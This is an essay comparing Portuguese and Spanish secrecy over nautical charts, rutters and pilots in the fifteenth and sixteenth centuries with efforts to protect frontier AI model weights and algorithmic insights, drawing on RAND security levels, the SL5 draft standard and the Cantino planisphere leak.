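# Iberian secrecy over charts and pilots, and what its leaks suggest about protecting AI model weights

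## What Portugal and Spain knew, and what AI developers hold

Between the 1430s and the 1560s, Portuguese and Spanish seamen opened regular sea routes from Europe to West Africa, the Caribbean, India and the islands of present-day Indonesia, and learned to cross the Pacific in both directions. The two crowns wanted these routes for their own subjects, so they licensed pilots, regulated charts and tried to keep both out of foreign hands. French, English and Dutch rivals still obtained charts, sailing directions and pilots. Historians disagree about how deliberate the secrecy was and how well it worked. The history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies now hold AI systems that they, and some governments, want to keep from thieves and competitors. Like the crowns, these companies have to guard knowledge that many other people use every working day.

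### Why a ship was not enough

Off north-west Africa the trade winds blow from the north-east and the Canaries Current runs the same way, which helps ships sailing to Guinea but hinders them on the way home. Portuguese ships therefore returned by leaving the coast and sailing out into the open Atlantic, for a good while getting hardly any nearer to Portugal, until they met winds that would carry them in. Sailors called this the *volta do mar*, the turn of the sea. Portuguese ships reached Elmina, in present-day Ghana, in 1471, according to a chronology from BHS Portugal, a historical society, and the homeward loop from there became known as the *Volta da Mina*.

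The route to India needed another loop, in the southern hemisphere. The prevailing winds there made it hard to follow the African coast, and The Map as History, an educational site, describes how Vasco da Gama and later captains swung far out to the west to pick up the strong westerlies of the South Atlantic. Beyond the Cape of Good Hope, timing mattered as much as course, because the monsoon winds of the Indian Ocean reverse with the season and a captain who arrived at the wrong time could wait months for them to turn. Spain's Caribbean route used the circling winds of the North Atlantic, which *The Discovery of the Open Sea*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, compares to a merry-go-round. Ships sailed out on the trade winds and returned on the westerlies farther north.

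Navigators had to go to sea to learn the ocean winds. Mota (1972) argued in *Atlantic Winds and Ocean Currents in Portuguese Nautical Documents* that sailors knew the steadiness of the north-east trades, the variable winds to the north of them and the Canaries Current well before 1490. By the end of the century the Portuguese had also confirmed that the wind patterns on either side of the equatorial calms mirror each other. The Pacific took longer. Fernández-Armesto recounts in *Maps and Exploration in the Sixteenth and Early Seventeenth Centuries* that Spanish expeditions needed from 1520 to 1565 to establish its wind system. He describes the oceans of the time as a set of wind corridors that few navigators ever left. Finding such a route took decades and many ships, but a sailor could reveal the essential part by telling someone to steer away from land and keep going until the wind changed.

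Pilots also had to know where the ship was. In the Mediterranean they used dead reckoning, which meant holding a compass heading, estimating the distance travelled, and correcting their position when they next saw land, usually within a few days. Ash, in *Navigation Techniques and Practice in the Renaissance*, explains why this worked poorly in the Atlantic, where a pilot looking for Madeira or the Azores had to find a small island after a long run with no landmarks. So in the second half of the fifteenth century, Portuguese pilots adopted two astronomers' instruments, the quadrant and the astrolabe, simplified to measure only the height of a star or the sun above the horizon. They began with the Pole Star. Early quadrants were marked with the star's height at known places instead of degrees, so a pilot could tell whether he was north or south of Lisbon without understanding latitude.

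Near the equator the Pole Star drops out of sight, and from about 1485 pilots learned to use the noon sun. For an observer north of the sun the sum is

latitude = 90° − height of the noon sun + declination,

where the declination is the sun's angular distance north of the equator on that date (negative when it is south). A noon sun 60° high on a day when the declination is 10° puts the ship at 40° north. An astronomer had to compute the table of declinations, but any pilot could carry a copy. He could then make for the latitude of his destination, well to the east or west of it, and run along that line until he arrived. Longitude was another matter: nobody could measure it accurately aboard ship until the middle of the eighteenth century.

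How well the method worked on a rolling deck is doubtful. Fernández-Armesto knows of no sixteenth-century reading of even rough accuracy that anyone took at sea with a latitude instrument. But Sandman, in *Spanish Nautical Cartography in the Renaissance*, reports that Spanish pilots complained throughout the century about latitude errors of half a degree (about 55 kilometres) or less on their charts, which suggests that they had some way to measure latitude. Most likely, the accurate figures came from instruments on shore, where a quadrant was easy to use, and at sea pilots relied at least as heavily on experience.

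### Charts, rutters, treatises and pilots

In *Knowledge Exchanges between Portugal and Europe*, Vila-Santa (2024) counts pilots, sailors, chartmakers and cosmographers (trained experts who made charts and instruments and taught or examined pilots) among the carriers of this knowledge, along with charts, treatises and written sailing directions. Some of these were much easier for a rival to take than others.

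A nautical chart showed coasts, ports and a web of compass lines, and from about 1500 a scale of latitude. With a pair of dividers, a pilot could in principle read off the heading and distance between any two places on it. Spanish navigation textbooks described two ways of making a chart: building it from a sailor's report or copying a pattern. Building one from a report took judgement, and the astronomer Simón de Tovar remarked at the end of the sixteenth century that few cosmographers knew how. Sandman calls copying much easier and more common, and in Spain every pilot's chart was supposed to be a copy of one official pattern, the *padrón real*. Working charts were cheap and drawn on paper, probably with little decoration. A competent draughtsman left alone with one would have needed a day, perhaps a few days, to copy it.

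A rutter was a set of written sailing directions for a particular route. *Nautical Rutters and New Bodies of Knowledge* (Ribeiro, Salomoni and Leitão, 2025) lists the contents of oceanic rutters as courses, distances, latitudes, currents, prevailing winds, the behaviour of the compass, and the animals and plants a crew might sight on the way. Mota adds that the newest rutters set out the safest and quickest track given how winds and currents changed. For much of this period, a stolen rutter was probably a greater prize than a stolen chart. Seamen preferred rutters to charts until well into the seventeenth century, according to Fernández-Armesto, and with good reason, since charts rarely recorded hazards, anchorages or winds and began to show depths only around 1570. Several hundred Portuguese and Spanish rutters from the late fifteenth to the late seventeenth century survive, nearly all in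 manuscript, and a clerk could copy a short one in a day.

Navigation treatises taught methods that worked on any ocean. José Vizinho, a Portuguese cosmographer, compiled the earliest of these manuals in the 1480s. The oldest surviving printed edition, from 1509, has a calendar, a table of declinations, and instructions for finding the height of the sun and the Pole Star. A reader could learn from it how to find his latitude anywhere, but not when to leave for India.

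None of these documents contained the pilot's skill. An apprentice acquired that by repeatedly sailing the same routes under a master, learning the landmarks, tides and hazards and how to judge a ship's speed by feel. In Seville, the crown's House of Trade, the Casa de la Contratación, came to require a course of lectures before its pilots' examination, but a candidate first had to prove that he had spent several years at sea and knew his intended routes from experience. Much of this knowledge was never written down. Ash cites the historian Pablo Pérez-Mallaína's count of signatures in lawsuits before the Casa, in which about a quarter of the pilots could not write their own names. The cosmographer Martín Cortés, introducing his 1551 textbook, admitted that sea voyages were hard to explain "by wordes or wrytynge". A rival could not copy this skill, so he had to hire a pilot, capture one,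 or spend years training his own.

The Iberians had taken some of the knowledge they guarded from other peoples, and many of the secrets of Lisbon and Seville were secret only from other Europeans. Columbus wrote that he seized people in the Caribbean to get information from them. According to Portuguese tradition, a Muslim pilot drew a chart of India for Vasco da Gama. In 1512 Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded the Portuguese in Asia, sent home a Javanese map that he called the best thing he had ever seen. It was lost in a shipwreck the following year.

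### Monopoly, Tordesillas and the Moluccas

Portugal made its money from monopoly. According to Alegria, Daveau and colleagues in *Portuguese Cartography in the Renaissance*, a series of papal bulls gave Portugal the sole right to discovery, conquest and commerce in the lands its ships reached, and gold and slaves from West Africa paid for the voyages. In Asia the Portuguese mostly set themselves up in ports where merchants already traded. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that they added the sea route. The route was worth hiding because a competitor who learned it could reach the same markets and bid for the same goods.

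Portuguese ships on these voyages carried captive Africans to Europe, the Atlantic islands and the Americas, and Spanish ships carried the men who conquered Mexico and Peru. Secrecy about routes protected slaving and conquest as well as the trade in gold and spices. The leaks did not rescue the victims, because the English, French and Dutch who learned the routes went on to trade in slaves and found colonies of their own.

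Portugal and Castile also had to stay out of each other's territory. The Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494 divided new discoveries along a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Castile taking the lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. Neither side could measure longitude at sea, so neither knew exactly where the line ran. This mattered more once both had reached the Moluccas, a few small islands in eastern Indonesia that were then the only source of cloves. The Portuguese had arrived by way of India, and Magellan's Spanish expedition by way of the Pacific. If the line continued round the far side of the globe, neither could be sure whose half the islands were in.

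Modern measurement puts the Moluccas a few degrees inside the Portuguese half. Sixteenth-century measurement could not settle the question, because estimates of the width of the Pacific were commonly out by 50 per cent. A narrow Pacific suited Spain, because it brought the Moluccas closer to America and so onto the Spanish side. Fernández-Armesto lists the king of Spain's claim to the islands among the reasons why people believed the ocean was narrow. In 1526 Giovanni Vespucci, working in Seville, drew a world chart that put Spanish flags on the Moluccas and conceded Brazil and India to Portugal, but showed no boundary. Three years later the Treaty of Saragossa called for a joint committee to draw a chart with a new dividing line in the East Indies, which would be the legal boundary. No such chart survives, and it may never have been drawn.

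Charts were used to support territorial claims as well as to navigate, which made secrecy difficult from the start. A pilot's chart was most valuable when no rival had seen it, but a chart could support a claim only if the other side saw it. Many surviving charts are handsome and were probably gifts, some for foreign dignitaries, and historians generally believe that they contain the same geography as the charts pilots took to sea.

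### Weights, insights and complements

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at the limit of current capability. Their most valuable technical secrets fall into two categories.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, developers spend months and a great deal of money adjusting these numbers until the model performs well. The result is a set of computer files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model, though they won't learn from the files how to build the next one. They can use the model without paying the developer or being monitored, and can train it further for their own purposes, possibly including removing its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

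Algorithmic insights are closer to that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are scattered through source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' heads, and some could be passed on in a brief conversation or read from a screen at a glance. The advice to steer away from land before turning for home was a secret of this kind. Someone who steals an insight can use it to train better or cheaper models, and can keep doing so after any stolen weights are out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such losses could erode a technological lead and in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. RAND grades the protection of weights and of insights on separate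 five-level scales.

Weights resemble a chart in that a thief can copy them, while the insights resemble a pilot in that getting them often means recruiting somebody. But weights also contain the skill itself, whereas a chart was of limited use without a pilot. That makes them closer to a pilot whom a thief could duplicate overnight, which had no equivalent in the sixteenth century.

In both cases, the secret is also only part of what a rival needs. A merchant in London or Amsterdam with a perfect rutter for India still needed ocean-going ships, crews, backers willing to wait a very long time for a return, and either somewhere to trade or the guns to force his way in. Someone with stolen weights needs advanced chips, electricity and engineers, and exploiting a training insight at the frontier takes far more of all three. After a leak, the holder may therefore lose its lead at once, years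 later, or never.

This comparison combines separate evidence from historians of navigation and analysts of AI security to ask how long valuable knowledge stays with its holder when a state tries to keep it there. Answering that requires two measurements. Time to leak is the time between the holder gaining a piece of knowledge and a rival first obtaining it. Time to capability is the time between the holder first using that knowledge and a rival doing the same. Time to capability mattered more to a crown that depended on income from the route to India, because the crown lost money when a rival began sailing the route.

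## The rules that guarded charts, and the rules that guard weights

Spain controlled its charts and pilots from Seville, and Portugal from Lisbon. The Casa de la Contratación, founded by the Spanish crown in 1503, had authority over everything to do with the Indies, and navigation was a fairly small part of its work. From 1523 it answered to the Council of the Indies, which travelled with the royal court. Historians know Seville's routine in some detail because its chartmakers spent decades denouncing one another to the authorities, and much of the testimony survives, though most of the charts do not.

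### From a pilot's report to a pilot's chart

In August 1508 King Ferdinand made the Florentine explorer Amerigo Vespucci Spain's first pilot major, the official who taught and licensed pilots and checked their charts. Sandman explains that the king was worried because pilots were using many charts that disagreed about where places lay and what course to sail between them. Vespucci was to draw a single chart of all the lands Spain had found in the Indies, the first *padrón real*, and everyone else was to copy it. It was meant to make charts better and more uniform, and the same system later served secrecy as well.

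Pilots supplied the information. Anyone who found a new island, bay or port had to report it on his return, and in 1527 the king told all pilots to keep a daily record of their courses, landfalls, distances and latitudes. The pilot and the ship's master signed the record, handed it in at Seville or Santo Domingo, and swore that they had stopped nowhere else. The oath may also have discouraged smuggling. Officials never fully enforced these rules, and in 1575 the Council's chief cosmographer was still asking for detailed written reports.

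The Casa collected the pilots' statements in a book that went with the pattern chart. In 1510 Vespucci was drawing the chart at his house, but the next year the Casa's officials ruled that it should stay in a box locked with three keys. Presumably different people held the keys, so nobody could open the box alone. The chart and the book were still supposed to be kept in a locked box in 1590, when the cosmographer Domenico Vigliarolo petitioned to make the pilot major, Rodrigo Zamorano, return them. The Council kept a second copy of the chart at court.

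Turning pilots' reports into a better chart was slow work. Alonso de Chaves, a cosmographer at the Casa, described the method in a textbook he never published. The chartmaker began with a well-known cape or river and drew it at its latitude. He took the next well-known place, checked its latitude and then its distance and compass bearing from the first, and filled in the coast between them. But the reports disagreed. One pamphleteer pointed out that three pilots on the same ship could differ about their position by a hundred leagues, roughly 600 kilometres. During a revision that began in 1535, a committee of cosmographers spent more than a year on pilots' reports and old charts without reaching agreement, until the councillor in charge made them vote on each disputed point. The rules required the cosmographers to meet every two weeks to correct errors, but Sandman found no evidence that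 they did.

Chartmakers then copied the pattern for sale. Martín Cortés's 1551 textbook describes how to lay thin paper soaked in linseed oil over the original, trace the coast, and transfer the line through smoked paper onto a sheet already ruled with compass lines. Only licensed makers could sell charts to pilots. The crown granted the first licences case by case, created the post of royal chartmaker in 1519 and added a royal cosmographer in 1523. The licensing rules were partly a way to guarantee makers' income, though they look like a security measure. The crown said it limited the number of makers to protect their trade, and fines for unlicensed sales went to the licensed maker.

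Each chart also had to pass inspection. The pilot major inspected charts alone until cosmographers joined him in the 1530s. By 1546 he checked a pilot's charts at the licensing examination and again before each voyage, and a port inspector looked for proof of those checks before letting the ship leave. The Council then added an inspection before sale. In 1566, after the pilots' guild complained of conflicts of interest, two experienced pilots joined the inspection committee, and the cosmographer who had made a chart could no longer help to judge it. Inspectors stamped the charts that passed, sent back those that needed correction, and destroyed those that could not be corrected. In 1592 Vigliarolo, who was not a neutral witness, accused Zamorano of breaking a lock on the box that held the official stamps and stamping blank sheets of paper, which he took home for an assistant to turn into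 charts.

A pilot needed a licence, and to get one he swore not to give, sell or lend his charts to foreigners. He was supposed to replace his charts with newer ones from time to time, and the rules required outdated charts to be destroyed, including old versions of the *padrón*. Historians know of no chart that a sixteenth-century Spanish pilot certainly took to sea, though Diego Gutiérrez's Atlantic chart of 1550 is probably typical of what pilots used.

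For some voyages the Casa also prescribed the route. In the volume by Ribeiro and colleagues, José María Moreno Madrid describes the rutters that the pilot major wrote for the Aviso ships, small fast vessels that carried official mail to and from the Americas. The admiral of a fleet received the rutter before sailing, as part of his legally binding instructions. A common closing paragraph forbade him, on pain of death, to enter any port before San Juan de Ulúa on the coast of Mexico. Many of the surviving examples were signed by pilots major who died in 1692 or 1727, so they are better evidence for the mature system than for its early years.

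Portugal's counterpart to the Casa was the Armazéns da Guiné e Índia, the Lisbon office that managed charts, instruments and pilots. Moreno Madrid (2021), in *Circulation and Contacts in Sixteenth Century New Cartography*, treats the two offices as answers to the same problem, a flood of new information from overseas. Both crowns relied on pilots, cosmographers and teachers of cosmography, and both used pattern charts, written navigational rules and oceanic rutters to organize the information. Lisbon's daily routine is much harder to trace than Seville's. The two offices probably had much in common, since several Portuguese chartmakers came to Seville with Magellan and one stayed for life, but Seville's use of a box with three keys and an inspector on the quay is not enough evidence that Lisbon had them too.

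### The bans and their dates

The earliest ban usually listed is also one of the least certain. Manuel I of Portugal reportedly confiscated nautical charts on pain of death in 1499, the year Vasco da Gama returned from India. Moreno Madrid, however, gives an order of 1504 as the first Portuguese attempt to restrict the circulation of maps. Some control seems to have existed by August 1501, when Angelo Trevisan, secretary to the Venetian ambassador to Spain and Portugal, wrote home that he would love to see the new discoveries on a map, but that Portuguese security measures made this very difficult. The 1499 story may therefore be broadly true, even if the king's exact order is uncertain.

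The terms of the 1504 order are clearer. Manuel prohibited making globes and reproducing maps of Africa beyond the Manicongo river, now the Congo. This limit was sensible because a chart that stopped at the Congo was still good enough for a ship trading in Guinea or at Elmina, but left out the coast that led towards the Cape of Good Hope and India.

In 1510 Spain's Casa forbade anyone to pass on charts or information about the Indies without its permission. Moreno Madrid dates to the same year the rules barring pilots from giving, selling or lending charts to foreigners and chartmakers from selling to them. The earliest example of the pilots' oath that Sandman found is in a licence of June 1551, and the surviving examinations become plentiful only after 1568. The general ban of 1510 is well established, but the oath may have come decades later.

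Captains also reportedly had orders to destroy their rutters if an enemy was about to take the ship. That would have been an obvious precaution, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other orders because the reports don't include its date or wording.

### Why the rules were hard to enforce

Officials had to "hide and disseminate the geographical knowledge" in their charts at the same time, as Sandman put it in a phrase that Moreno Madrid quotes. A chart locked in a box was safe, but sailors couldn't use it. The accounts for Magellan's expedition of five ships include payments for more than thirty charts. Every regular voyage to the Caribbean also needed charts, which spent months in the hands of men far from Seville. Sandman concludes that nobody expected the charts to remain completely secret.

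Inspectors could compare a pilot's chart with the pattern or look for a stamp, but both checks were for accuracy. None of the inspections Sandman describes could have shown whether a foreigner had traced the chart on the last voyage, so the Casa depended on the pilot's oath for that.

Handing out fewer charts was the obvious way to limit leaks, but it could leave pilots without the charts they needed. In disputes over chartmakers' monopolies, officials heard the argument that charts were too important to leave in one person's hands. In the 1590s, when there were fewer licensed makers than before, pilots complained that charts were expensive and hard to find. A pilot without a good chart endangered his ship, while a leaked chart might do no harm for years, so it is not surprising that officials tolerated a good deal of leakage.

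The system also made some charts worse. The law required every chart to match the pattern, but the cosmographers revised the pattern rarely and with much quarrelling, so it was usually out of date. The sharpest dispute, in the 1540s, was about compasses. A magnetic compass points east or west of true north by an amount that varies from place to place. Spanish compasses were corrected for Seville, and most pilots did not adjust them along the way, so a pilot who steered due west by compass to the Caribbean arrived about three degrees of latitude, more than 300 kilometres, south of where he had started. Pilots were used to this, and the traditional courses allowed for it. But a chartmaker could not keep those courses and also put both sides of the Atlantic at their true latitudes.

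Diego Gutiérrez drew charts with two latitude scales, three degrees apart, one for the Old World and one for the New. This gave each chart two equators, which appalled the cosmographers. Pilots liked the charts because they could plot the course they actually steered and read off the right latitude at each end. The charts were illegal because they did not match the *padrón*, the official pattern chart, but Sebastian Cabot, then pilot major, approved them anyway. Pedro de Medina, a rival cosmographer whom Cabot had tried to keep from using the *padrón*, took the matter to court.

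In February 1545 the Council of the Indies sided with Medina. It banned the two-scale charts and gave pilots a year to learn to use the official kind, although the Casa's own officials had advised that the change might be dangerous. One pilot testified that a colleague had been lost by following a course from a chart made to the official pattern. He testified during a bitter lawsuit, so his account needs some caution. There is stronger evidence that pilots preferred the two-scale charts, since several testified in 1551 that they had recently bought them.

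The main cause of this was the insistence on one official version, together with the slowness of the people who were supposed to correct it. Secrecy was also partly to blame, because Cabot could use the restrictions on access against a critic. Politics made matters worse, since officials wanted no chart to exist that could help Portugal in a boundary dispute. Around 1575 the Spanish court asked its ambassador in Lisbon to find out whether the Portuguese were falsifying their charts for the same reason. Some pilots paid to have their charts corrected, and Sandman suggests that they may have carried two, one for the inspector and one to sail by.

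### RAND's levels for weights and insights

AI developers have no equivalent of the Casa. The nearest thing to a common standard for protecting model weights is the voluntary scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that would probably stop a certain class of attacker. RAND also listed the methods an attacker might use, of which there are 38 according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

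Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added matching levels for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. They kept the five classes of attacker, and each insight level includes the protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack | Examples of what the insight level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
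| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments with code words; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separately encrypted compartments; strict travel policies; planted false information to trace leaks |
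| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No one with access to two top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Insiders are the exception to the third column. They have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. RAND defines even its highest level, SL5, cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

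The list of attack methods for insights has 44 entries in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code, steal credentials, undermine the access control system or bypass it, exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI, recruit or pressure people, eavesdrop on networks and rooms, break in physically, or compromise a supplier. Six methods are new since the work on weights, and most of those need little or no hacking. They include drawing out a secret in conversation, getting it from a former employee, and reading it over a researcher's shoulder. The study's twenty experts consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the greatest concern. They also thought that even amateurs could use several methods, such as using exposed passwords, because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

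RAND looked for real attacks as evidence that the attack methods work. Its view of which defences suffice at each security level relies much more on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their defences around compartmentalisation, dividing a secret so that few people or systems hold all of it. At ISL2 this is just a habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds written lists of who belongs to each compartment, enforced by access controls. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, so that a planted employee can reach only one part of the work, and at ISL5 the top compartments share no staff. Stricter compartmentalisation is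 harder because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The Casa did nearly the opposite, pooling everything its pilots learned in one chart and one book. Its working charts were weakly compartmentalised, since each often covered only the part of the world its pilot was going to. At the end of the century the Casa divided the pattern itself into six charts for different voyages, though Sandman gives no sign that secrecy was the reason. Magellan seems to have understood compartmentalisation better. According to one account, when he was trying to persuade the Spanish king to back his voyage, he showed him a map with the area of the strait he meant to sail through left blank.

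### Sealing a model in, and letting customers use it

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for reaching the top level, SL5. It was issued in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, which includes people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Its goal is for leading developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as secure buildings, specialised chips and vetted staff.

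Under this plan, the developer's research would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within the network, the systems that handle the most sensitive weights would sit in weight enclaves. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only software the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Critical operations would need two authorised people, a precaution similar to dividing the Casa's three keys among different holders. A physical device would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so the weights could not get out quickly even if every other defence failed.

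The limit works because weights are very large. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte, and that the enclave can send out one megabit per second (both figures are only illustrations). A full copy would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

The same connection could carry around 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team's results. It would not stop someone from leaking an algorithmic insight that fits in a paragraph. Size didn't protect charts either, since the pattern chart of the whole known world was only a sheet of parchment.

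A physical limit on outgoing data is less useful when the model has to earn money. RAND's 2024 study assumed that commercial models must be constantly available online, which makes them hard to isolate. If a million people are using a model at once and each receives ten words a second, the system has to send out roughly 480 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could copy out the same terabyte in less than five hours. The developer could still monitor the traffic for anything that did not look like an answer, but the physical limit would no longer protect the weights much.

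Sandman's paradox also applies to weights, but in a milder form. A pilot had to have the chart in front of him, because Spain could not keep it in Seville and send his ship its latitude on request. A customer needs only the model's answers, so a developer can serve millions of people without giving any of them the weights. RAND similarly notes that most staff can work through interfaces that resist copying. The paradox is more severe for insights, because researchers have to understand them to use them, and for a model's answers, because competitors can collect them to train their own models.

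Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the commercial problem. They designed the SL5 network for developing, training and internally running models, mainly at a company close to automating AI research. By then, they argue, a model's value will come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from serving customers. If they are right, the best-protected models will be ones the public does not use. Even then, they concede, isolation might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, because any transfer over the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

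### Which levels developers meet

No leading developer is known to have reached SL4, let alone SL5. Google DeepMind has said it meets SL2, the level its own safety framework recommended for its models at the time. OpenAI has said it has sufficiently reduced the risks, without specifying which attackers it can keep out. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, rates the frontier companies somewhat higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3. That would be enough against criminal gangs and insiders, but not against a determined state. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

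These ratings are hard to check, because a company that published the details of its defences would help attackers. Independent auditors could inspect the defences in private instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The Casa had a similar problem until 1566, when it stopped cosmographers from judging their own charts.

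Companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice promise "adequate cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout the models' lifecycle, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). "Adequate" is open to interpretation, which makes compliance harder to check than it was for a Spanish port inspector, who could look for evidence that a ship's chart had passed and hold the ship if there was none.

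### State controls on exporting AI

China's export rules are a closer modern parallel to the bans of 1504 and 1510. Companies there need a licence to export any technology on the government's restricted list, to which the government added several AI technologies in 2020. In principle, a state could control where a model's weights go and still let foreigners use the model's answers, an option that regulators of charts did not have.

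A state gains little, however, from restricting what foreigners already have. Moreno Madrid recounts that an agent of the Duke of Ferrara obtained a Portuguese map of the new discoveries two years before Manuel's order of 1504. The order could still slow the spread of further copies, but it could not recover that map.

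## Charts bought, copied or seized, and weights stolen

The Duke of Ferrara's map, a parchment world chart about a metre high and more than two metres wide, still exists. It is called the Cantino planisphere after Alberto Cantino, the duke's agent in Lisbon. It is the most famous leaked chart of the period, but historians disagree about whether Cantino had to steal anything to get it.

### Alberto Cantino's chart

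Duke Ercole d'Este sent Cantino to Lisbon in 1500 or 1501. The Portuguese had just reached India by sea, and Italian merchants, who had long resold Asian spices north of the Alps, were losing their German customers to Lisbon. Cantino stayed for almost two years. Moreno Madrid describes him as a diplomat with excellent access who attended the ceremony that made Vasco da Gama an admiral and visited King Manuel at his palace in Sintra. All envoys sent news home, but nobody can now tell whether the duke had also given Cantino secret instructions about maps.

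On 19 November 1502 Cantino wrote to the duke that he had obtained a Portuguese map of all the new discoveries. He had paid 12 gold ducats for it. The chart shows Africa in the middle, India and Southeast Asia to the east, and Newfoundland, the Caribbean and part of Brazil to the west. A red line marks the Tordesillas boundary, with Newfoundland and Brazil on Portugal's side. Notes in Portuguese describe what a merchant could buy in various places.

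The chartmaker kept updating the chart as ships came in, and McIntosh reconstructs the order in *The Cantino Planisphere of 1502*. The chartmaker first drew Brazil from the report of a ship in the fleet that had landed there in 1500. After Amerigo Vespucci returned from the same coast in September 1502, someone glued parchment over that part of the chart and redrew the coast with more place names, some possibly in Vespucci's own handwriting. The chart also shows islands visited by a fleet that reached Lisbon from India on 11 September. The latest addition, by McIntosh's dating, is a survey of Newfoundland that two ships brought home in October. If he is right, some of this information reached a foreign agent within weeks of reaching Portugal.

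Cantino took the chart to Genoa, left it with a Genoese diplomat and went on to Rome. Nicolò de Caverio, one of Genoa's leading chartmakers, copied it there before the duke received it. Caverio's own world chart dates from 1504 or 1505. Through the Genoese copies, Cantino's version of the New World spread to a long series of Italian and German maps, including Martin Waldseemüller's large printed world map of 1507.

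The original went to Ferrara and later to Modena, where it disappeared from the palace during a nineteenth-century uprising. A librarian found it in a pork butcher's shop, pasted on a screen, with its edges trimmed to fit.

### A stolen secret or an ordinary order

Since the 1920s most historians have treated the chart as an illicit copy of the Portuguese king's official pattern. Armando Cortesão and Avelino Teixeira da Mota, who catalogued the surviving Portuguese charts in 1960, called Cantino a secret agent who had corrupted a chartmaker employed by the crown. McIntosh also calls him a spy and says the 12 ducats went to an unnamed Portuguese official.

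Metcalf (2017), in *Who Cares Who Made the Map?*, argues that Cantino simply ordered a chart from a Lisbon chartmaker, probably Pedro Reinel, and that the trimming may have removed the maker's signature. She compared the planisphere with four other Portuguese charts, two of them signed by Reinel, by fitting them all to a modern coastline in mapping software. The planisphere and Reinel's older chart distort the Gulf of Guinea in almost the same way, including the size and position of its islands. Both also have a lion at Sierra Leone gripping a pole with a Portuguese flag. The planisphere and both of Reinel's charts show the coast of Portugal as a row of tooth-like segments. Metcalf grants that this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since many Lisbon charts may have shared the same mistakes, and a hired illuminator could have painted the lions.

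The case for a commission is stronger than the case for Reinel. The historian Joaquim Alves Gaspar, whose work Metcalf discusses, doubted that the chart copied the official pattern because it has so many errors of scale and misplaces well-known locations. (He suggested a third possibility, that the chartmaker drew it for some Portuguese nobleman or official and Cantino somehow diverted it.) McIntosh's chronology also supports a commission, although he tells the spy story. He concludes that some of the newest lands must have been added to this chart before they were added to the pattern. If so, the chartmaker had other sources, most likely the returning sailors.

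Other evidence suggests that the secrecy was real. Angelo Trevisan, the Venetian secretary who complained in August 1501 about Portuguese security, attributed it to the king's death penalty for anyone who gave out a chart of the voyage to Calicut in India. But on 3 December Trevisan promised his correspondent charts that reached Calicut and beyond. Unless he was boasting, he had got round the ban in less than four months. Moreno Madrid found no later trace of those charts.

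If Cantino bribed an official for a copy of the pattern, a few people in Lisbon held a secret and one of them was corrupt. Better locks or better pay for officials might have stopped him. If he commissioned the chart from a workshop, the geography was already common knowledge among Lisbon's chartmakers and pilots, and only their willingness to refuse foreign customers protected it. Locking up the pattern would have made no difference. Manuel's order of 1504 fits the workshop explanation better, because it restricted what chartmakers could draw. The commission could still have been illegal, and both parties may have known it.

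### Buying charts in Lisbon

Other foreigners bought charts in Lisbon. In August 1503 the Casa de la Contratación, then only months old, sent the navigator Juan de la Cosa there on what was almost certainly a spying mission. He bought two sea charts for 7 ducats. The Portuguese caught and imprisoned him, and Queen Isabella of Castile had to intervene to get him out. The charts still reached Seville, where the Casa's treasurer paid him 25 ducats, including the 7 he had spent.

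By the 1520s at least one chartmaker had become harder to buy from. In 1524, while Portugal and Spain were arguing over the Moluccas, the Spanish ambassador, Juan de Zúñiga, wanted charts by Lopo Homem, who had drawn the Portuguese official pattern. He had a contact close to the Portuguese court, a Spanish cosmographer working for the king. Vila-Santa quotes his regretful report that Homem's charts were hard to get because Homem was allowed to make them only for the king. Around the same time, King John III gave Homem new rewards and confirmed him as official chartmaker. This is one of the few cases where restricting a chart seems to have worked, and it depended on one maker having good reason to refuse. Even so, a member of the Spanish negotiating team obtained other Portuguese charts without leaving Spain, from pilots and chartmakers who had changed sides.

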